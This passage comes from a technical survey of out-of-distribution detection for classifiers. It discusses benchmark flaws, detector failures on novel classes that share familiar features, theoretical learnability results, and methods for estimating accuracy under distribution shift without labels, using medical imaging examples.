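Fine-tuning BEiT v2 on the larger collection more than halved the misses for maximum logit without improving accuracy. The best score still varied by network. Relative Mahalanobis distance had the best average over all the networks in the study but was the worst of these six scores on DINOv2.

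Pretraining may improve detection partly because it includes classes that the benchmark treats as unseen. SSB-hard, for example, takes its 980 classes from ImageNet-21k, and EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k's labels before the test, so it had probably learned to recognise many of the objects that the benchmark counts as new. Such pretraining can still be useful, because a hospital's network could also be trained on many more diseases than it will report. But the benchmark result gives little idea of what happens with an object that no training set contained.

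Large pretrained models have not solved the hardest cases either. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports nearly perfect AUROCs on most of its image tests, using Mahalanobis distance on features from DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels. But with a DINOv3 model of 6.7 billion weights, the best of the 21 detectors still accepted 64.4% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 80.2% for ResNet-50.

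Out-of-distribution detection with vision-language models depends heavily on the list of words used. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) tested a large CLIP model with ImageNet's classes as the known ones. On plants, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 16% for MCM. On ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are closer to the known ones, NegLabel did worse than MCM, with an FPR95 of 63% compared with 47%. NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps those least similar to the class names, so it tends to leave out the words needed to detect classes close to the known ones.

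Rozumnyi and colleagues tried other lists on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the FPR95 was 74.6% with WordNet and 58.6% with a list built from a language model's suggestions of 20 close relatives for each class. It fell to 13.8% with the true names of the OOD objects. The models can tell most of these objects apart, but a user would have to name the unfamiliar objects in advance.

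### How benchmarks have misled

Many benchmarks treat a whole dataset as OOD because its labels differ from the known classes, even though its images may contain those classes. For example, a photograph labelled "kitchen" is a poor OOD test for an ImageNet classifier if it shows a teapot, which is an ImageNet class. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of the images in Places, a popular OOD dataset for ImageNet, overlap with ImageNet's classes. If 60% of the "OOD" images were familiar, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of familiar images would get an FPR95 of 57%, and a detector that wrongly flagged more of the familiar images in the OOD set would score better.

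The 2023 study *In or Out?* introduced NINCO to correct this. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein selected its 5,879 photographs by hand and checked that none contained an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also cleaned samples of 11 older datasets, and Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the cleaned samples into one set of 2,715 images. EVA02-L's lowest FPR95 was 12.2% on this set, compared with 25.3% on the uncleaned Places. The two sets contain different kinds of image, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

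If images of new classes also differ in photographic style, a detector can succeed by responding to the style instead of the class. ImageNet-OOD addresses this problem as well as contamination. It contains 31,802 images from ImageNet-21k, chosen so that mainly the class changes and all inspected for known objects. EVA02-L's lowest FPR95 was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO.

Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that both sets still include images from outside ImageNet's own collection, and that detectors might exploit the difference. They instead started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that a relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each image using reverse image search and a language model's description, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled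 as an electric ray. These images come from the same source as the familiar ones, but people had once mistaken them for a known class, so the 65% FPR95 is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

The choice of images can also be unfair to one method. ImageNet-O contains only images on which a ResNet-50 was confidently wrong, which puts MSP on a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

Tuning can also produce misleading results. In some early studies, researchers chose detector settings using the OOD test images themselves. Lee and Kang (2026) found in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that testing on other images from the same OOD dataset isn't enough to fix this. They fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset, then tested them on the other half and on a dataset not used for fitting. The table gives the AUROCs.

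| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted on OOD images | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 scores combined | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All features combined | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, combining all the features seemed to raise the detector's score by nearly 14 points, but lowered it by 6 when the OOD images came from a new source, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise one dataset. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD prescribes, did not inflate the score in this way.

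### Full-spectrum evaluation

Full-spectrum evaluation adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the familiar images used in the tests so far. The detector must accept these shifted images, such as a blurry photograph of a dog when dogs are a known class, while still flagging new classes. Zhang and colleagues found that this was much harder for all the methods they tested.

In the X-ray example, suppose a new scanner leaves the first two features of a pneumonia image at 5 and 1 but raises the third to 1. The image now has the same features as the hand, so every score in the table is the same for both, and no threshold can accept one and flag the other. Jaziri and colleagues found similar overlap in practice. On CIFAR-10, several detectors separated familiar images from altered ones and from new classes, but their scores could not reliably distinguish altered images from new classes.

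Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, studied a related problem in which bad weather or a faulty sensor affects known and new classes alike. They applied 15 strong corruptions to both groups. On ImageNet, the AUROC of detectors that rely on training statistics, such as Mahalanobis distance, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to about 50%. Their method, which continually updates its estimates of the typical features of known and OOD images from the incoming images, scored at least 9 points higher than the others. In the main tests, however, half of the incoming images were OOD, which makes the OOD group much easier to estimate than usual.

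Full-spectrum evaluation rewards a detector for accepting any image of a known class, even one too damaged to classify reliably. A hospital would usually want that image flagged.

### When OOD inputs are rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common OOD inputs are, which AUROC, FPR95 and FAR95 ignore. If a share $p$ of inputs is OOD and a detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of familiar inputs, the share of alarms that are right is

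$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while also flagging 33% of familiar inputs. The 33% is BERT Base's average false-alarm rate in the 2020 study when the OOD inputs were unrelated text. The detector raises 95 true alarms and $0.33 \times 9{,}900 = 3{,}267$ false ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are correct.

The user can instead set the threshold so that the detector flags only 5% of familiar inputs. The table compares this choice with the first one, using the best FPR95 for EVA02-L on two datasets.

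| Detector and threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of OOD inputs, FAR95 of 33% | 95 | 3,267 | 2.8% |
| Accepts 95% of familiar inputs, FPR95 of 16.9% (NINCO) | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| Accepts 95% of familiar inputs, FPR95 of 65.0% (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 35 | 495 | 6.6% |

A detector that catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs could flag at most 95 of the 9,900 familiar ones, or about 1%, if at least half of its alarms are to be right. The first detector would look far better in a test where half of the inputs are OOD, with 74% of its alarms right.

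## What can out-of-distribution detection not catch?

Even on strong networks, the detectors in the previous section missed many images of new classes that resemble the known ones. Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve this, because a detector built on a classifier does not directly measure what the user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known class to choose. OOD inputs often produce unusual features or high uncertainty, so the detectors work much of the time, but nothing in a classifier's training guarantees this.

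### New classes with familiar features

A classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Fur might be enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

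As with the X-rays in the previous section, no score can separate inputs that have the same features. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does, because it is an extreme case. A network that has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, must learn much finer distinctions.

Detection can also fail when the network has learned the right features, because a distance score combines them with many irrelevant ones. In four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 feature directions along which familiar and OOD images together varied most, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing these directions requires examples of the OOD images, and in one network the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection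 of textures and plants.

### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Networks can have low confidence on familiar images. For example, many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one answer is correct. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. A false alarm on an ambiguous image can still be useful, since a person may need to look at the image anyway, but it doesn't show whether the image is ambiguous or belongs to a new class.

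Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks was nearly as confident on dogs as on trucks. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD datasets. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, MSP also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images (the FPR95), and maximum logit, energy and entropy each averaged above 60%.

Detectors can do better than these averages, which include small and old networks and cover only scores computed from the logits. In the previous section, the best of 21 detectors on EVA02-L accepted 1.2% of the plant photographs, which are one of the three datasets used here.

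The same problem occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained Transformer, after it was trained on MNLI. At the usual threshold, it accepted 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, about the rate that guessing would give. Accepting them may be correct, because SNLI has the same task and the same three answers as MNLI. QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, is more clearly unfamiliar, but BART still accepted 83% to 88% of it.

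### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues estimated the best possible detection performance by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD images, then testing it on further images from the same two sources. They call this classifier an oracle because an ordinary detector is not trained on the OOD images. They call one minus its AUROC irreducible error, meaning that no method using those features could remove it. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 network.

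A linear classifier is only a proxy for the best method, though, and a better one may exist. Suppose a feature is close to −2 or 2 in familiar images and close to 0 in OOD images. Half of the familiar images lie above the OOD images and half below, so a linear score has an AUROC of about 50%. Distance to the nearest training example would separate the groups almost perfectly. The true limit for features $\phi$ comes from ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio

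$$\frac{q(\phi)}{p(\phi)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of familiar and OOD features, but nobody knows these distributions exactly. The limit also applies only to one set of features, and another layer or another network might separate the images better. In their tests, however, the best of six ordinary detectors never did better than the linear classifier, so there is no direct evidence that the proxy was too pessimistic.

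The gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors may matter more in practice, because the features contain information that the detectors don't use. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap using a different signal, the way a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels identified OOD inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The gap was large for one newsgroup topic, where the detectors scored 51% to 60% and the classifier 88%, and much smaller for memos in a document collection, where the detectors scored 91% to 94% and the classifier 98.5%.

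Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a working detector appear to fail. The AUROC for memos was originally 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as OOD, but the training data for both the network and the detector included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

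### What training on outliers costs

Li and colleagues measured the drawbacks of outlier exposure by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Training with outliers improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

The networks trained with outliers also became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and their accuracy fell by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10-C and two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. One likely reason is that the networks learned to spread their probability over many classes when shown outliers, and a blurred or unusual photograph of a known class resembles the outliers in some ways.

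The size of the loss is uncertain, because the experiment used one type of network, one set of outliers and three training runs. The choice of datasets may also have increased it. Like Tiny ImageNet, STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, so the networks may have learned to be uncertain about ImageNet photographs in general. That would not explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are damaged versions of CIFAR-10 test images. A hospital that expects both new scanners and new diseases would need to measure accuracy on images from another scanner before adopting this method.

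### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with more data?

Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty, which should be high where the network has seen no training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the network sees more familiar data. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights and no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs from new classes. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from a fixed network's features. As they added training data, its out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary last layer.

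The argument assumes that the data eventually determine every weight. Take a last layer with two classes and uncorrelated features. Under the Laplace approximation, the variance of one weight after $n$ training examples is about

$$\frac{1}{1/s^2 + n\,h\,v},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the prior, $v$ is the average squared value of the feature in the training data, and $h$ is the average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ for the predicted probabilities $\pi$. The table uses $s^2 = 1$ and $h = 0.1$.

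| Average squared value of the feature | Variance after 1,000 examples | Variance after 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a feature is always zero in training, the weight on it keeps its full variance however many examples the developer adds. The first-layer weights on the black corner pixels of MNIST digits are an example. If an OOD input activates such a feature, the network's epistemic uncertainty about that input remains high.

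In the second row, however, even slight variation in the feature reduces the variance given enough data, although the developer may not have that much. The remaining uncertainty also doesn't help detect the dogs in the three-class experiment, because their features resemble those of cats and every additional cat makes the network more certain about the dogs. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing for new classes with familiar features, but too strong as a claim about all OOD inputs.

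### Why density models fail too

A density model learns $p(x)$, which measures how common an input is in the familiar data. Li and colleagues point out that several studies, including one by Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found that such models can give OOD images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. This can happen even though a density model doesn't depend on the features a classifier learned, and so seems to avoid the problem with the dogs.

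One reason is that density is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{OOD})}{\Pr(\text{ID})} \times \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $q(x)$ is the density of OOD inputs. A density model estimates $p(x)$ but not $q(x)$.

Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. Familiar values have the distribution $N(0,1)$, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values have the distribution $N(2,1)$. The likelihood ratio is then

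$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{2x-2}.$$

A value of −3 is rare among familiar values, so a density model would flag it. But the ratio there is $e^{-8}$, so if familiar and OOD values are equally common, the chance that −3 is OOD is about 1 in 3,000. A value of 2 looks more normal because its density under the familiar distribution is much higher, yet the chance that it is OOD is 88%.

Even a density model that fits the familiar data perfectly has an AUROC of only 85.5% in this example, while ranking the values from low to high gives 92.1%. But a developer can safely switch to ranking only if they know that OOD values tend to be high. If the OOD distribution were $N(-2,1)$ instead, the same ranking would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the density model would still have 85.5%. The density model is a reasonable compromise here, but it is not the best method in either case.

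When inputs have many values, a density model can rate OOD inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones. Suppose each familiar image consists of 3,072 independent values from $N(0,1)$, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. Leaving out a constant, the log density of an image is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$, which averages −1,536 for familiar images. For images with half the contrast, whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5, it averages −384. The model therefore rates practically every low-contrast image as more familiar than the familiar images.

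A typicality test avoids this mistake by checking whether some property of the image has its usual value. The length $\lVert x\rVert$ is close to 55 for familiar images and 28 for low-contrast ones, so a test based on length separates them easily. But the developer has to choose the property. The average of the 3,072 values is close to zero in both groups, so a test based on the average might miss the low-contrast images.

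Density also depends on how we measure the input. If we replace each familiar value in the one-dimensional example with its percentile, the familiar density becomes the same everywhere, so the density model can no longer rank values, but the likelihood ratio does not change.

Experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this analysis. They trained models of different sizes to estimate the density of face photographs, then used them to detect CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The poorest models detected these images badly, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as the density estimates improved. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plants fairly well but failed badly on textures.

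Density models can still be better than the alternatives. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. They left certain groups, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, out of the training data and tested whether various scores would flag them. Among groups from the Boston hospital in the study, only newborns were clearly detectable. Two simple methods that model the patient data itself struggled with many of the groups, but less than the networks' uncertainty scores did.

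The difference was clearer for corrupted records. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one measurement at a time by 10 to 10,000. Most of the uncertainty scores did worse as the error grew, ending well below an AUROC of 50%, because the networks were more certain about the corrupted records than about the originals. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts this behaviour for ReLU networks far from their training data. The two methods that model the data did not have this problem.

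### When can detection be learned?

These failures raise the question of whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend an analysis that they first published in 2022. They consider a family of possible situations, each consisting of a familiar distribution and an OOD distribution. The algorithm receives $n$ familiar examples $S$ and chooses a score $A(S)$. Detection is learnable if

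$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\sup_r \text{AUC}(r;D) - \text{AUC}(A(S);D)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every situation $D$ in the family, where $r$ ranges over all the scores the algorithm could have chosen and $\epsilon(n)$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, with enough familiar data, the algorithm must come close to the best possible score in every situation. Fang and colleagues also define a version for the error rate.

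Detection is provably not learnable if the family includes every possible situation, because familiar and OOD data may overlap. The one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the OOD distribution could be either $N(2,1)$ or $N(-2,1)$. The familiar data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm has to choose a score without information about which one applies. The best score for each situation has an AUROC of 92.1%. Ranking by distance from zero averages 85.5% over the two, and no single score can average more. In at least one situation, the algorithm therefore falls at least 6.6 points below the best score, and more familiar data cannot help.

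Ruling out overlap between in-distribution and OOD data does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this holds even when the algorithm may use as many examples as it needs in each situation, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection remains difficult because a finite set of examples leaves gaps. If the training data contain body temperatures of 36.4°C and 36.6°C, 36.5°C could still be OOD. The table lists assumptions that make detection learnable when there is also no overlap.

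| Further assumption | Learnable? | Is there a fixed number of examples that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| A minimum gap between familiar and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a maximum size |
| A density without abrupt changes, for familiar or OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a maximum size |
| A convex familiar region, with no holes or dents | No, with two or more features | – |
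| A convex familiar region and a continuous familiar distribution | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a general algorithm, which accepts an input only if it is in-distribution in every situation consistent with the training data. If the gap is always larger than $\tau$, this algorithm is nearest-neighbour detection with a threshold of $\tau$, which accepts every input within a distance $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill the familiar region.

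Filling the region may take an enormous number of examples. Suppose the familiar region is a cube with sides of length $10\tau$, divided into cells so small that any two points in the same cell are within $\tau$ of each other. One training example per cell would then be enough, but the number of cells grows from several thousand with three features to about $10^{15}$ with ten. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such a cube, which may be one reason detectors work better than this calculation suggests.

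Whether the assumptions hold also depends on how the algorithm represents the inputs. Photographs of cats and dogs may well be separate as images, but their features overlapped in the three-class network of Li and colleagues, so a detector that used only the features could not exploit a gap between the images. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ in both class and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, which agrees with the benchmark results in the previous section.

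### What a perfect detector would miss

Even a detector that flagged every OOD input and nothing else would miss a classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the classifier is right on 90% of the others, it makes 990 mistakes on familiar inputs and 100 on OOD ones. The detector would prevent only the OOD mistakes, about 9% of the total. To catch the rest, the user needs a score that identifies doubtful answers, such as a well-calibrated confidence.

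A perfect detector would also miss concept shift, a change in the correct label for the same input. For example, a new guideline might require follow-up for smaller lung nodules. If 8% of X-rays show nodules that now need follow-up because of the guideline, their correct labels change, and the classifier's accuracy could fall by up to 8 percentage points. The X-rays have not changed, so every score computed from them has the same distribution as before. Only new labels, or news of the guideline, can reveal the problem.

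Label shift is nearly as hard to detect from single inputs, because the inputs within each class look the same as before. A monitor that compares whole batches of images may detect the change, as the next section explains.

For models with no fixed list of classes, it isn't clear what a perfect detector should flag. Lin and colleagues, who created OODBench, note that some recent research tries to detect failures instead, treating inputs the model gets wrong as OOD and inputs it gets right as familiar. This target is closer to what users need, and by definition it includes mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data. But a detector would still need labels to detect a change in the correct answers.

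### Broad pretraining and known outliers

Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for networks that learned only a few classes. A network pretrained on a very wide range of images learns many distinctions that its current task doesn't need. If it can already tell cats from dogs, it can detect a dog even when the task includes only cats. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining usually helps, and their results support this. The table gives the FPR95 of the maximum logit for the smallest and largest of these networks.

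| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14, pretrained on a much larger collection | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Pretraining roughly halved the misses on ImageNet-OOD, but 45% of the images still went undetected. Larger networks gained useful features for this dataset only slowly, and ordinary detectors still scored well below the linear classifier trained on OOD images. Much of that gap disappeared when Li and colleagues used OOD images to select the relevant features. Better features are therefore not enough without a way to identify which ones matter.

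Sometimes a developer knows what kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to expect. A hospital can predict that its chest X-ray system will occasionally receive X-rays of hands or knees, and it can collect examples of them. Detecting these inputs then becomes ordinary classification, and the objection that the network has never seen OOD data no longer applies.

Training a network on collected outliers helps it detect only similar outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else. They used cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the third class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

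The developer can avoid the loss of accuracy from outlier exposure by leaving the main network unchanged and using a separate detector for known outliers. The linear classifier that Li and colleagues used as an oracle could serve as this detector. Relying on it alone would be risky because, as Lee and Kang found, such a detector may mostly learn to recognise one dataset. A hospital could run the detector for knees and hands alongside a general out-of-distribution score.

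### Flagging only harmful shifts

Perhaps a detector should ignore shifts that don't harm a model's predictions. Ulmer and colleagues compared records from the Boston hospital with records from many other American hospitals and found the two sets almost completely separate, but networks trained on one set still predicted deaths well on the other. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged nearly every patient from the new source.

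When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data, the uncertainty scores barely detected these patients. Yet the AUC for predicting their deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. This may be partly because deaths among emergency patients are harder for any model to predict. Either way, doctors would have received worse predictions without a warning.

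Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a detector that responds mainly to shifts that affect the model. It combines two quantities. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ measures how the model's output changes with each part of the input, and $\nabla \ln p(x)$ gives the direction in which inputs become more common in the training data. A diffusion model estimates the second quantity. With $\Delta f$ for the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, the score is

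$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \ln p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

Its average is zero on the training distribution. On a shifted distribution $q$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla \ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

The average therefore depends only on the part of the shift that lies in directions to which the model is sensitive.

For example, suppose each training input has two independent values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn from $N(0,1)$, and the model computes $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$. The score is then $r(x) = x_1 - x_2$. If both values rise by 7.1, the model's output does not change and the average score stays at zero. If $x_1$ rises by 7.1 and $x_2$ falls by 7.1, the average score becomes 14.2. Both shifts move the data equally far from the training distribution, so a density model would assign them equally low likelihoods.

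Kozyra and Reinert tested the same idea on handwritten digits. Moving a digit within a larger black frame hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, and the score stayed near zero. Rotating the digits lowered accuracy and raised the score. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish between the two changes.

TASTE's gains were modest on the larger benchmarks, which combined new classes with adversarial changes and, for CIFAR-10, image corruptions. On CIFAR-10, TASTE had an average AUROC of 63.0%, compared with 60.8% for ViM, the next best method. On ImageNet, a modified version averaged 79.9%, compared with 76.1% for Mahalanobis distance. On the standard OOD datasets alone, however, it scored 84.9%, compared with 94.3% for ViM. These tests count every altered image as OOD, including those the classifier still gets right, so they do not directly measure how well TASTE separates harmful shifts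 from harmless ones. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the diffusion model and that developers have no simple way to check whether that model is good enough.

More fundamentally, a shift can change a model's output without making it wrong. If the correct answer in the two-value example is $x_2 - x_1$, the model makes no mistakes after either shift, yet the second one raises an alarm. A shift can also change the correct answer without changing the output, which is more dangerous. If a pneumonia network is insensitive to the signs of tuberculosis, its gradient in those directions is close to zero, so TASTE will tend to miss those signs too.

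## Can a system tell without labels that it is failing, and abstain in time?

A hospital that starts using a pneumonia classifier soon has thousands of new X-rays, but it learns the correct diagnoses slowly, if at all. It could try to estimate the classifier's accuracy from the X-rays alone, or pass the doubtful ones to a doctor. Both can work, but only for some shifts in the data, and the hospital cannot fully determine from the X-rays which shift has occurred.

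### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose the same set of X-rays from a new hospital could have either of two sets of correct diagnoses, and a classifier would be right 90% of the time under one and 40% under the other. A method that uses only the images must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases. An estimate of 65% is off by 25 points either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the cases.

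Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier requires assumptions strong enough to determine $q(y|x)$, the rule linking inputs to labels in the new data, and is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for those data. To see why, suppose two classifiers differ only in their answer for X-rays with a certain shadow. If we knew both accuracies, we could work out from the difference how many of those X-rays show pneumonia.

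Even when only a few kinds of shift are possible, a system may not be able to tell without labels whether it is failing. Suppose half of the training patients have pneumonia, and X-rays show a shadow in 90% of them and in 20% of healthy patients. A network that predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow is right 85% of the time. At a new hospital, the share of X-rays with a shadow falls from 55% to 27%. Either covariate shift or label shift could explain the fall.

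| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a shadow who have pneumonia | 82% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 81% |

Under either assumption, the hospital can estimate accuracy by reweighting its old labelled examples, using $q(x)/p(x)$ for covariate shift and $q(y)/p(y)$ for label shift. But it has to know which assumption applies, because although the two accuracies are fairly close here, most pneumonia predictions are right in one case and most are wrong in the other. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from, but in practice a new population and faulty data can arrive together.

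### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a simple estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled examples held out from the training data, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold $t$ that 10% of those examples fall below.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled inputs below $t$. If it is 25%, predict an error rate of 25% and an accuracy of 75%.

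In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the confidence,

$$\Pr_{\text{ID}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr) = \text{error}_{\text{ID}}, \qquad \text{predicted error} = \Pr_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr).$$

The number of inputs below the threshold has to match the number of errors, but they need not be the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated either, which is an advantage over using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy. ATC can also use negative entropy as the score, and that version usually did best.

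Garg and colleagues describe a case where ATC estimates the error rate exactly. A network relies partly on a real sign of the class and partly on a shortcut, and the shift changes only how often the shortcut misleads. Suppose the shortcut misleads on 20% of familiar images and the network gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 10%. The images below ATC's confidence threshold all come from that 20%, because the shortcut and the real sign agree on the rest. If the shortcut misleads on 50% of new images, the error rate and the share of images below the threshold both rise from 10% to 25%.

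ATC can also predict that accuracy has risen when it has fallen. In the earlier example of a noisy scanner, the variance of the network's one measurement $g$ doubled within each group of patients, from 1 to 2, and accuracy fell from 84% to 76%. The extra noise also made extreme values of $g$ more common, so fewer X-rays fell below the threshold, and ATC predicted an accuracy of 86%.

In tests on real data, ATC did much better than the competing methods. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling. In the third column, the estimated error rate is the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree.

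| Data and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of animal, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of animal, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of object, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

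New subtypes, such as a breed of dog absent from the training data, caused the largest errors for every method. An accuracy estimate that is typically 11 to 18 points off is little help in deciding whether to keep a classifier running. Garg and colleagues used labelled, shifted images of familiar subtypes to correct a confidence-based method. The correction reduced its average error on new subtypes of animal from 24 points to 13, which was still worse than ATC without such a correction.

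### Agreement on the line

For many shifts, the accuracies of different networks before and after the shift lie close to a straight line on a probit scale. A developer who knew the line could use it to estimate a network's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before, but fitting the line normally requires labels from the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line without those labels, using agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements of pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

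In outline, a developer collects several networks, measures how often each pair agrees on familiar and on new inputs, and fits a line to the results. The developer then applies that line to a network's known accuracy. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = 0.972\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar}) - 0.274.$$

For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the line fitted to agreements between networks predicts 71% accuracy on the shifted data (a probit value of 0.84 maps to 0.54). The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 69%. Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most 2 percentage points on datasets where the agreements form a line.

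A developer can also partly check the method without labels, by seeing whether the agreements lie on a line. The table compares how well a line fits the accuracies with how well a line fits the agreements.

| Shift | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
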